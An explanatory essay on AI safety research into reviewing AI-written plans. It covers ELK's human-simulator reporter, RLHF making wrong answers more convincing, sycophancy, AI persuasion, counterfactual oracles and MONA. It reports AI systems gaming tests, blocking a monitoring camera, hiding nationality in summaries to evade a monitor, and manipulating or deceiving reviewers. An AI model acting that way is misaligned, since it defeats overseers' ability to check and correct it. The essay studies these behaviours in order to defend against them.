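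One reader asked what would have happened if Wentworth's user had asked the AI whether sharing the design was a good idea. That question may well have worked, because it covers bombs without mentioning them. But to answer it, the AI needs to know what the user would regret, and answers to broader questions depend more on the AI's model of what people care about.

The remaining option is to let the AI pick the consequences that it predicts the reviewer would mind. A simple way to do this is to rank them:

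priority = probability that it happens × how much the reviewer would mind

Suppose there is an 80% chance that wells across the border will dry up, and a reviewer who thought about it would rate the harm at 50. Multiplying the two gives a priority of 40. Dust from the construction site is certain but rates only 2, so its priority is 2. If the value model wrongly rates the dry wells at 1, their priority falls to 0.8, which puts them below the dust, and they may not appear in the report.

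| What the report contains | How the reviewer could miss a harm | What the reviewer has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every predicted consequence | It is buried, or the description is too vague | The AI's predictions, honesty and choice of words |
| Answers to a fixed list of questions | Nobody put it on the list | The AI's predictions and honesty, and the foresight of whoever wrote the list |
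| What the AI predicts the reviewer would mind | The AI did not expect the reviewer to mind | The AI's predictions, honesty and value model |

One participant in the 2012 debate argued that an AI able to pick out the outcomes that matter to people and summarise them clearly would be as hard to build as a fully friendly AI. Another noted that the AI shows alternatives alongside its plan, but presumably doesn't show alternative summaries or explain how it made the summary.

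Reviewers can partly solve this by combining the methods. They could read the AI's selection and the answers to a fixed list of questions, then read a random sample of what the AI left out. If 1 in 1,000 of the omitted consequences would matter to them, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, and takes 25 hours to read. That is a reasonable test of whether the value model often leaves out important things. If only 1 in 100,000 matters, the same sample has a 3% chance of including it, so reviewers would probably miss a rare but catastrophic consequence such as the bomb.

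### Predictions, values and honesty

For a reviewer to learn about a harm from the AI, the AI has to predict it, recognise that the reviewer would mind, and report it truthfully. The chance that all of this happens is a product:

chance that the report reveals a harm = *P* × *V* × *H*

Here *P* is the chance that the AI predicts the harm, *V* the chance that it then recognises the harm as important, and *H* the chance that it then reports it truthfully. If each is 95%, the AI truthfully reports about 86% of harms, and the reviewer has to find the rest unaided. In the water example, wrong data about the rock is a failure of *P*, leaving out the neighbours' wells is a failure of *V*, and describing hidden control software as leak detection is a failure of *H*.

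People can test the AI's predictions by comparing them with what happens. They can test its model of what people care about by showing people the consequences of past projects and checking whether the AI predicted their objections. Its honesty is harder to test, because someone has to know what the AI predicted without relying on its report.

We should also expect *P* and *V* to improve as AI systems become more capable, since a better understanding of the world includes a better understanding of people. But greater capability doesn't guarantee that *H* will improve, and an AI that understands people better is also better at working out what they would believe.

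### Reporting what is true or what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows how an AI could learn to give false answers without anyone intending it. "Latent knowledge" is what a model has worked out but does not include in its output.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI operates its many locks and sensors. For each possible sequence of actions, the AI predicts what the security camera will show, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and then tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond on its pedestal. To predict that video correctly, the AI has to take the tampering into account, but the people watching see nothing wrong.

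So a second component, called the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the AI's internal calculations. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it will stay honest in cases they can't judge.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The *direct translator* reports, in human terms, what the AI predicts has happened to the diamond. The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. In simple cases, both give the same answers. But when the AI has tampered with the camera in a way people can't detect, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is safe.

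Training scores can't distinguish a simulator from a translator as long as people answer every training question correctly. If people make mistakes, the simulator scores higher. Suppose they label 10,000 cases and get 20 wrong. A perfect simulator repeats their mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels. A perfect translator answers those 20 cases correctly, so it matches only 9,980.

The simulator may also be easier to learn than the translator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules. In their example, an AI tracks every cell, while people see only the number of living cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator only has to store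 the rules of thumb that people use to reason about objects, so its size grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is the simpler program, and a training method that favors simple programs will find it first.

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its own researchers' work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the result with a joke in which a person asks an AI for a superintelligent insight. The AI calculates what that person is most likely to believe and answers that the person's outgroup causes all problems. The person is delighted.

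A plan-only AI with this fault would make human review almost worthless. Its report would contain the opinion the reviewer would have formed anyway, and the reviewer would mistake it for independent confirmation. Improving the AI's model of people would not help, because the AI would only imitate them more accurately.

It is uncertain how likely this is. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible way for it to fail. They thought that training on easy questions might well produce an honest reporter, because translating what the AI already knows may be the most natural way to answer. Their examples show that developers can't assume it will.

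### Does understanding people's values settle the matter?

Language models have made one of these kinds of trust look much easier to earn. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that researchers at MIRI had expected it to be hard to give a machine a usable account of what people value. He cited Yudkowsky's story of someone who wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, which a genie can grant in ways that injure her, and a talk in which Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room by following its instructions literally. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, usually did what its users meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected that models would soon be able to judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as well as an average person.

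MIRI's side usually replied that nobody had doubted a powerful AI would *understand* human values. Soares recalled people arguing that it could learn them simply by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that "the hard bit is in making it care".

Barnett agreed that understanding human values is different from caring about them, and did not claim that GPT-4 cared about people. He claimed that GPT-4 did more than understand, because it stated its judgments where people could read and use them. An AI that only understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. A year later he admitted that he had worded the post carelessly, and restated his point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models mostly carry out instructions as people intend them rather than following them literally to an extreme.

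This is good evidence about *V* for reviewing plans. A model that can distinguish ordinary good outcomes from bad ones would probably reflect that a province cares about its neighbours' wells, or that a town doesn't want bombs in its garages. It would at least be much better than a display that lists only what its programmers thought of.

It is much weaker evidence about *H*. On ordinary ethical questions, the honest answer is usually the one people would expect, so an honest model and a human simulator would both impress Barnett. They differ only where people would be wrong, and he did not test GPT-4 on such cases. His standard of an average person's judgment may also be too low for unfamiliar consequences. Wentworth pointed out that people don't fully understand what they want, and sometimes discover that they don't want what they asked for only after they get it.

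One critic accepted that models had roughly learned human values but argued that a rough version becomes dangerous as AI systems become more powerful, because a stronger search needs a more exact goal. This matters more for choosing plans than for reporting on them, because a search for high-scoring plans tends to find places where the scores are wrong. A report only has to mention the dry wells, and in the earlier ranking they would still come out ahead of the dust if the value model rated them at 3 instead of 50. So a value model that is too crude for choosing plans may be good enough for identifying problems to report.

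### Must the AI share human values?

A surveyor who doesn't care about a client's neighbours can still warn the client that a building project would drain the neighbours' wells. The surveyor only has to know that the wells matter and mention them. Similarly, an AI that knows what people value and reports honestly should be enough for the review itself, because the reviewer is the one who needs to care. Christiano and colleagues take a similar view of much more ambitious uses. They hope for good outcomes from an AI that is as smart as its unaligned rivals, understands people to some minimum standard, and honestly answers questions about the futures it predicts. It would need to know very little about what people in the distant future will want.

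But an AI that doesn't share human values is likely to send more harmful plans to the reviewer. The best reviewer in the first section's example cut the odds that a plan was harmful to a ninth, which was enough because harmful plans were rare. If Bensinger is right about ambitious plans, the odds could start at 99 to 1 or much worse. Starting from 99 to 1, the same reviewer would reduce them only to 11 to 1, so about 92% of the approved plans would be harmful. To bring that share down to about 1%, the reviewer would have to catch 99.99% of the harmful plans. Reports might make that possible if they were extraordinarily honest and complete.

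Something also has to make the AI honest. A surveyor has reason to report honestly because he or she has a licence and a reputation to protect. An AI may know what an honest report would contain and still produce a different one, so MIRI's distinction between understanding and caring applies to honesty too. Honesty is probably easier to aim for than human values as a whole, because nobody has to settle what is good. Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond example partly because whether the diamond is still in the room is a question of fact. Some researchers try to make an AI honest by designing it so that it gains nothing from a false report.

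Even a fully honest reporter of this kind would miss some harms. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement made by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips. Five years after seeing it, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends their time making them. The viewer can look back over those five years and find nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues doubt that their methods could make an AI report manipulation this subtle.

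They suggest comparing the many advertisements that would have looked equally acceptable to the viewer beforehand. If almost all of them would leave the viewer indifferent to paperclips, a version of the viewer who loves paperclips is suspect. They call this their current best guess and note that it could go wrong. For example, if most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, the comparison would make sanity look suspicious.

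An ordinary plan could have the same problem. The province's water plan might include a publicity campaign that leaves people content to lose their river. If a reviewer asks whether people will mind once the river is gone, an honest AI will correctly answer no.

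## What happens when plans are selected for winning approval?

The publicity campaign in that example would change people's minds after the province had adopted the plan. A plan, or the report that comes with it, can also sway the reviewer before the decision, and ordinary AI training may favour the plans that do this best.

Anyone who trains a plan-writing AI has to decide which plans to reward, and a LessWrong user argued that two ways of doing this both cause problems. If trainers reward every plan that sounds likely to succeed, however objectionable, the AI will learn to write effective plans that nobody is willing to use. If they reward only plans that look nice enough to carry out, they encourage plans that manipulate whoever reads them. The user concluded that nobody knew how to train an AI to be better than humans at real-world planning and also safe to ask for answers.

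To address this problem, the reader suggested that the AI could remain unsure whether its rewards represent what people approve of or what they really want, and look for plans that score well on both. But the reader admitted that more training data wouldn't help the AI tell the two apart, so its guesses about what the rewards represent must include "what people really want" from the start. The reader also suggested predicting whether seeing a plan would make the operator more favourable to later plans, and counting that as manipulation. This would catch flattery, but also a plan that taught the operator something true and useful.

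### Selection needs no intent

Selection for approval is any process, in training or in search, that favours plans because reviewers approve them. Suppose an AI drafts many reports on the water plan, and only some mention the wells across the border. Reviewers reject more of the plans whose reports mention the wells, so training makes such reports rarer, until the AI hardly ever mentions the wells. Nobody asked the AI to conceal them, and it doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone. The reports are still misleading in the sense defined earlier, because they omit the wells as a result of reviewers' reactions.

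Even without misleading reports, training on approval can remove the protection that review would have given. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 plans, and a reviewer approves every harmless plan and rejects 90% of the harmful ones. Trainers then use the reviewer's judgments to train the AI until it writes only plans that the reviewer would approve.

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
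| Harmless plans | 900 | 989 |
| Harmful plans the reviewer would reject | 90 | 0 |
| Harmful plans the reviewer would approve | 10 | 11 |
| Harmful share of all plans | 10% | 1.1% |
| Harmful share of approved plans | 1.1% | 1.1% |

After the training, the AI writes far fewer harmful plans, but the approved plans are no safer than before. The reviewer used to catch 90% of harmful plans and now catches none. An organisation that lists "we trained it on human approval" and "a human approves every plan" as two safeguards is counting the same judgment twice.

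This example also assumes that training doesn't change the ratio of harmful to harmless plans among those the reviewer would approve. If harmful plans look better than harmless ones, for example because their reports leave out bad news, stronger selection will increase the share of harmful plans.

### The best of 1,000 plans

A simple model shows what selection does when reviewers make random mistakes. Let *V* be a plan's true value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reviewer gives the plan a score *x*, which is *V* plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The variance of the scores is then 1 + *s*², of which only 1 comes from real differences between plans. So, on average, only that fraction of a high score is real:

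expected true value of a plan with score *x* = *x* / (1 + *s*²)

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The table gives average results when people choose the best-scoring of 1,000 plans.

| Reviewer's error | Score of the chosen plan | Its true value | Chance that it is worse than an average plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
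| None (*s* = 0) | 3.24 | 3.24 | none |
| As large as the real differences (*s* = 1) | 4.58 | 2.29 | about 0.1% |
| Three times as large (*s* = 3) | 10.25 | 1.03 | about 14% |

With a poor reviewer, the chosen plan looks about ten times as good as it is. Selection still helps, because a plan picked at random would be worth 0 on average. It also makes disasters less likely. About 2.3% of all plans have a true value below −2, but the chosen plan has less than a 0.1% chance of being that bad, even when *s* is 3. Searching harder also helps a little. With a million plans instead of a thousand, the plan the poor reviewer rates highest would score about 15.4 and be worth about 1.5.

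So random mistakes alone should disappoint reviewers more than endanger them. A much worse result requires a different kind of error.

### Heavy tails and lopsided errors

Suppose the reviewer is usually fairly good (*s* = 1), but one plan in 1,000 has some feature, perhaps an impressive but irrelevant statistic, that adds 20 points to its score whatever its true value. If a search includes such a plan, that plan will win. The chosen plan's average true value is then about 1.6 in a search of 100 plans, 1.0 in a search of 1,000, and 0.6 in a search of 3,000. Larger searches give worse results because they are more likely to include such a plan.

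With far more plans, the value would start to rise again, because many plans would have the feature and the search would be choosing among them. But a still rarer feature may be worth 400 points, and an even rarer one 8,000. This is roughly what statisticians mean by a heavy-tailed error. The probability of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*, so extreme errors remain likely enough to matter.

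Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens in the limit. If the error is independent of the true value, has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value has, then

expected *V* given a score of at least *t* → ordinary average of *V*, as *t* → ∞

In other words, the plans with the highest scores are no better on average than plans picked at random. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If the errors instead have light enough tails and there is no limit to how good a plan can be, the expected true value rises without limit as scores increase.

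Developers usually try to contain such errors by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues showed that this may not help when the errors have heavy tails. A model could behave almost exactly as before but, very rarely, produce an output with an enormous score. This could raise its average score without limit, with hardly any penalty and no real improvement.

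Kwa and colleagues found some reassuring evidence about present systems. They tested two reward models, which are programs trained to predict how people will rate an output, and most of the tests indicated light tails, although one was ambiguous. A rating scale with a maximum also prevents the catastrophic case. But nobody has measured the tails of human errors about ambitious plans.

Independence is probably the more doubtful assumption. In an example adapted from the same work, a reviewer judges very good and very bad plans perfectly but makes large random errors about plans whose true value lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero and have light tails, but nearly all the most extreme scores go to plans in that range, so even very strong selection ends up with plans worth at most 1.

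Something similar could easily happen with superhuman plans, because reviewers presumably make bigger errors about plans they don't understand. Suppose half of 1,000 plans are easy to follow (*s* = 1) and half are obscure (*s* = 3). The best obscure plan will score about 9.6 and the best clear one about 4.3, so an obscure plan will almost always get the top score. But its expected true value is only about 1.0, against 2.1 for the best clear plan. A reviewer who knew both values of *s* could fix this by dividing each score by 1 + *s*², which means being much more sceptical of impressive plans that are hard to follow.

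In his list of dangers on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that people who rate AI outputs make systematic, predictable errors, which an AI like the human simulator would learn to repeat.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to observe this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to finish training a language model. People rate outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs the reward model scores highly.

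The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly rely on simple tests.

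| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they isolate how convincing the mistakes were. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained models' programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own tests.

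Wen and colleagues then tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was not much better than guessing on the new programs.

These results are now disputed. In *Is the evidence in ‘Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF’ valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code, which they said made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. According to their longer write-up, the reward model for the reading task never received the story, and the software cut passages short in most examples. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They described their own evidence as incomplete. In the LessWrong version of the critique, they question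 whether ordinary training produces the effect, but do not deny that an incentive to mislead exists.

The critique seriously weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. A reward model that isn't given the story can reward an argument only for how it sounds. But the reviewer of a superhuman plan is in a similar position, because they can't check the facts that would settle the question. So the flawed experiment may be better evidence about reviewing such plans than about the chatbots it was meant to represent.

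Other work supports the general idea without settling how large the effect is. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the share of responses with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%. In a test set called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with technically true statements. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes a case from a product already in use. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became so sycophantic that it endorsed a user's apparent claim to be God. An outsider can spot that sort of flattery much more easily than a slightly optimistic report about groundwater.

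### What persuasion experiments imply for reviewers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared skilled human persuaders with leading AI systems that, unlike the models in those experiments, were told to persuade people. British participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

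In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

These findings don't show that an AI could talk an engineer into approving a bad dam. Policy opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, while an engineer can test claims about a dam site by drilling into the rock. The participants were not looking for faults, and they risked at most a pound. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect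 and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A reviewer should want to be persuaded by good reasons. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asks why, if AI is so persuasive in studies, there is no evidence of it persuading people outside them.

The reason for the AI's advantage is more worrying for reviewers than the size of the advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved. Accuracy seemed to matter much less. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up (correlation of 0.05). If plan reviewers react the same way, a report may win approval partly because it makes many claims,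 whether or not they are true.

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to writing as much and as fast as a human, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests giving reviewers short reports and not having them hold rapid live conversations with the AI. But a short report leaves out more of a plan's consequences. Reviewers could instead search a long written record at their own pace, though Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this.

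A waiting period might also help. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the study didn't measure how much of the effect would fade in the few weeks a government might be willing to wait, and rereading the report may persuade a reviewer again.

### Can reviewers learn from plans that go wrong?

Reviewers can improve, which has been left out of the argument so far. They can compare approved plans with what happened, learn which kinds of report were too optimistic, and trust those kinds less in future. They can also pay specialists to examine a random sample of approved plans in depth and, in training, heavily penalise any that are misleading.

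Let *g* be the average reward that a misleading plan gains by looking better than it is. If specialists audit a share *a* of plans and recognise a share *d* of the misleading ones they examine, a penalty *p* makes misleading plans a losing strategy when

*a* × *d* × *p* > *g*

If reviewers audit 5% of plans and detect 80% of the misleading ones they audit, the penalty for a misleading plan has to be more than 25 times the gain from it. A penalty that large would be harsh for human employees, but in training it is only a number, so reviewers can discourage misleading plans without examining every plan closely.

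In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual rather than apparent correctness. The models became more accurate, and their mistakes fooled people far less often. This would be reassuring for any plan whose results people can observe easily and often, such as software changes or small adjustments to the canal gates. For plans whose results take longer to appear, *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulated hindsight as a remedy for the faults of RLHF. A simulation could let people judge a plan by its consequences without waiting for them, but it can show only the harms that the simulator predicts.

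When *d* is zero, no audit rate or penalty will discourage a trick, because the specialists can't recognise it. Penalties may even make such tricks more common. Yudkowsky warns that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect, and the same reasoning applies to audits. If specialists reliably catch false statements but not omissions, training will remove the false statements and may replace them with omissions.

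Penalties also depend on feedback arriving in time, so they suit Christiano's many modest projects much better than Yudkowsky's single decisive plan. This is one reason some researchers would rather build an AI that gains nothing from approval.

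## Can an AI be built with no stake in what the reviewer decides?

If people switch an AI off before anyone reads its answer, it can't gain anything from how readers react. But if nobody scores the answer either, the AI has no reason to make it useful. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to get useful answers while keeping this protection.

They deliberately assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest reward by escaping, and could print at least one answer that would eventually lead someone to release it. An ordinary oracle in this position would print that answer.

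### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Their *counterfactual oracle* works like this:

1. People ask about something they can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle prints its answer.
3. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the real result and scores the answer against it.
4. On all other occasions, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

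Let *F* be the true value, *o* the oracle's answer, and *E* the event that nobody sees the answer. A common way to score a forecast is −(*F* − *o*)², which penalises large errors heavily. Then

expected reward = probability of *E* × expected value of −(*F* − *o*)² given *E*

The oracle maximises this by giving the average value of *F* that it expects if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it is rewarded only when the answer goes unread.

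Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a simple neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 without a public prediction earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on public ones. An oracle scored on its public answers would score better by predicting 10.5, which would come true because people read it (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle has no reason to make such self-fulfilling predictions.

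People who want a warning often want a forecast that doesn't account for how its readers will respond. For example, a provincial government that asks how many towns will run out of water next summer wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the forecast, so that it can act.

The design has some practical limits. The automatic scoring has to be impossible to manipulate. If an answer is hidden, people must not ask another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict what happens after they read the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if people hide 1% of them, they have to ask about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so people would not have to give up any real answers.

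Plans pose a more basic problem, because a plan achieves nothing unless somebody reads and uses it. If the province asks for a dam design and nobody sees the answer, nobody builds the dam, and there is no result to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out a similar problem with asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if people test the treatment even when the answer is hidden, which they can do because they already know which treatment they asked about. To test a hidden plan, machines would have to carry out something that no person had read, which would remove the human review. An automatic system could instead grade the plan without carrying it out, but then the oracle would gain from writing whatever that system scores highly.

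So a counterfactual oracle can help with plans only by making predictions about plans that people already have.

### Choosing from a short list

The same paper describes a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can choose only from a list of answers that people believe are safe. In the most extreme version, it can answer only yes or no. People read its answers, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards, so it does have a stake in how they respond. Its safety comes from having very few ways to influence them.

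Suppose engineers write 16 water plans, check each one, and ask the oracle to choose the best. Its choice carries only 4 bits of information, too little to contain a persuasive report. The worst it can do is choose the worst plan on the list, which is still safe if all 16 are.

The users then have to judge the choice. For a list of *n* company shares, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest rewarding the oracle according to how its chosen share performs over the next week:

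reward = (*n* − rank of the chosen share) / (*n* − 1)

The best share earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0. A choice between research projects is harder to judge, because nobody knows how well the rejected projects would have done. One proposal is to fund the oracle's choice along with a random project from the list, and reward the oracle for how much better its choice does. The province could do this with small irrigation schemes, but it would be unlikely to build a second dam for comparison.

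A low-bandwidth oracle can still make self-fulfilling predictions, for example if investors buy a share because the oracle named it. It is best suited to questions whose right answer does not depend on what the oracle says.

Safe answers can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, and they ask each of two oracles for half of a 10-bit answer. The two halves can form any of 1,024 messages, some of which may be harmful even though each half is safe alone. A province that asked for a dam design one small choice at a time would have the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want each oracle to maximize only the reward for its next answer, and people to settle one oracle's reward before consulting another.

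The main drawback is that people have to write the plans. The oracle may predict better than anyone which of the 16 will work, but it can't propose a plan of its own.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

A team at Google DeepMind kept the AI's freedom to devise its own plans and changed how training rewards it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, called their method "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in what counts towards the reward for a step:

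- ordinary training: the step's immediate reward + the rewards for all later steps
- MONA: the step's immediate reward + an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later

The overseer makes this judgment without seeing the outcome. Suppose an AI first writes the safety tests for a dam and then designs the dam. Ordinary training would reward it for writing lenient tests, because its design would then pass more easily. Under MONA, it earns credit for the tests only if the overseer thinks they are good.

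Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In each, an early step could make it easier to earn an undeserved reward later.

| Task | What the AI learned from ordinary training | What it learned from MONA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write very simple tests that bad programs could pass | To write programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests |
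| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | To hide the nationality in the summary's wording | To decide without using nationality |
| Push one of two boxes into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera with a box and push both boxes in | To push in one box |

The first two tasks had two steps each and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model. The box task was a simple simulation on a grid, with 1 point for each box and a penalty of 0.01 for each step. The camera ended the task when it detected a box falling in, so blocking the camera could nearly double the score. The AI was more likely to cheat when its training took more future steps into account.

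In the loan task, the researchers constructed the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinarily trained model avoided almost all of these penalties, but its decisions still depended on nationality. For example, when an English applicant and a Welsh applicant each earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary described the English applicant's finances more negatively. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

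The penalty for mentioning nationality may not be why the model hid it. In one run, the researchers mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to send hidden signals, but weaker evidence that the monitoring caused it to do so.

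The protection also disappeared when the researchers based approval on results. When a fixed copy of a model finished each loan decision and its score was used as the approval for the summary, the hidden signals came back. This is a reason to be cautious about simulated hindsight, which may expose a misleading report but also rewards the AI for arranging consequences that look good to the reviewer.

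Under MONA, the AI still gains from making its current step look better than it is, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If a plan-only AI writes a whole plan in one go, the plan is a single step, so MONA does nothing to stop a misleading report. MONA helps more if people divide the work into stages small enough to judge accurately.

MONA also gives up some capability. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would struggle to learn such a move, because the overseer would have rated it badly. A superhuman plan has the same problem unless the AI can explain it well enough for the overseer to see its value. MONA can still produce better plans than people would write themselves, because overseers can recognise a good step that they would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues did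 not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix most cheating in those systems.

### Separating a claim from a fact

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid training on approval entirely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system would have no memory of earlier questions and no goals in the world.

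Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit developing the idea. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give a formal argument that training is unlikely to make such a predictor dangerous.

An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing, including lies, mistakes and expressions of what people want. Scientist AI would instead learn from data that distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X". Most text would be recorded as who said what and when, and only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would be recorded as facts. For example, the data might record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor would learn that the society made this claim, and would have to estimate separately whether it is true.

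When the predictor explains why someone claimed X, it also has to consider whether X is true. Suppose a contractor reports that the rock under a dam is sound. Contractors say this about 95% of sites with sound rock, but also about 60% of sites with bad rock. If half of all sites are sound, then

chance that the rock is sound, given the claim = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 61%

A model that imitated contractors would say the rock is sound 77.5% of the time. The predictor could answer both what a contractor would say and whether the rock is sound, but a reviewer who asks about the rock should get the answer to the second question, 61%.

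This is meant to avoid the "human simulator" described earlier, which outputs what people would believe. It works only if the predictor learns to use the plain sentence "the rock is sound" the way people mean it. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect this to happen because one fact can explain many separate claims and measurements, but they treat it as an assumption that developers need to test. They specify what the data labelling must achieve but don't give a complete method, and they accept that the predictor might contain information that it can't put into words.

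### Training that ignores consequences

The other central idea is *consequence invariance*, which means that training must never favour a predictor because of what its answers would cause. Training scores the predictor on a fixed set of data, and gives the best possible score to the probabilities that follow from the starting assumptions and that data. For example, the predictor may learn that publishing a certain forecast would start a bank run. Training can penalise it for getting the probability of the bank run wrong, but not for causing one.

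The formal definition imagines relabelling future events in a way that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. Swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin is a simple example. If σ is such a relabelling, a consequence-invariant predictor *Q* satisfies

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

where *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability it gives to *y* in context *x*. A predictor that tried to bring about heads would fail this test, because it would not treat tails the same way. Bengio and colleagues don't expect a half-trained predictor to pass, since its errors will be uneven. They require the training process to treat any predictor and its relabelled version equally.

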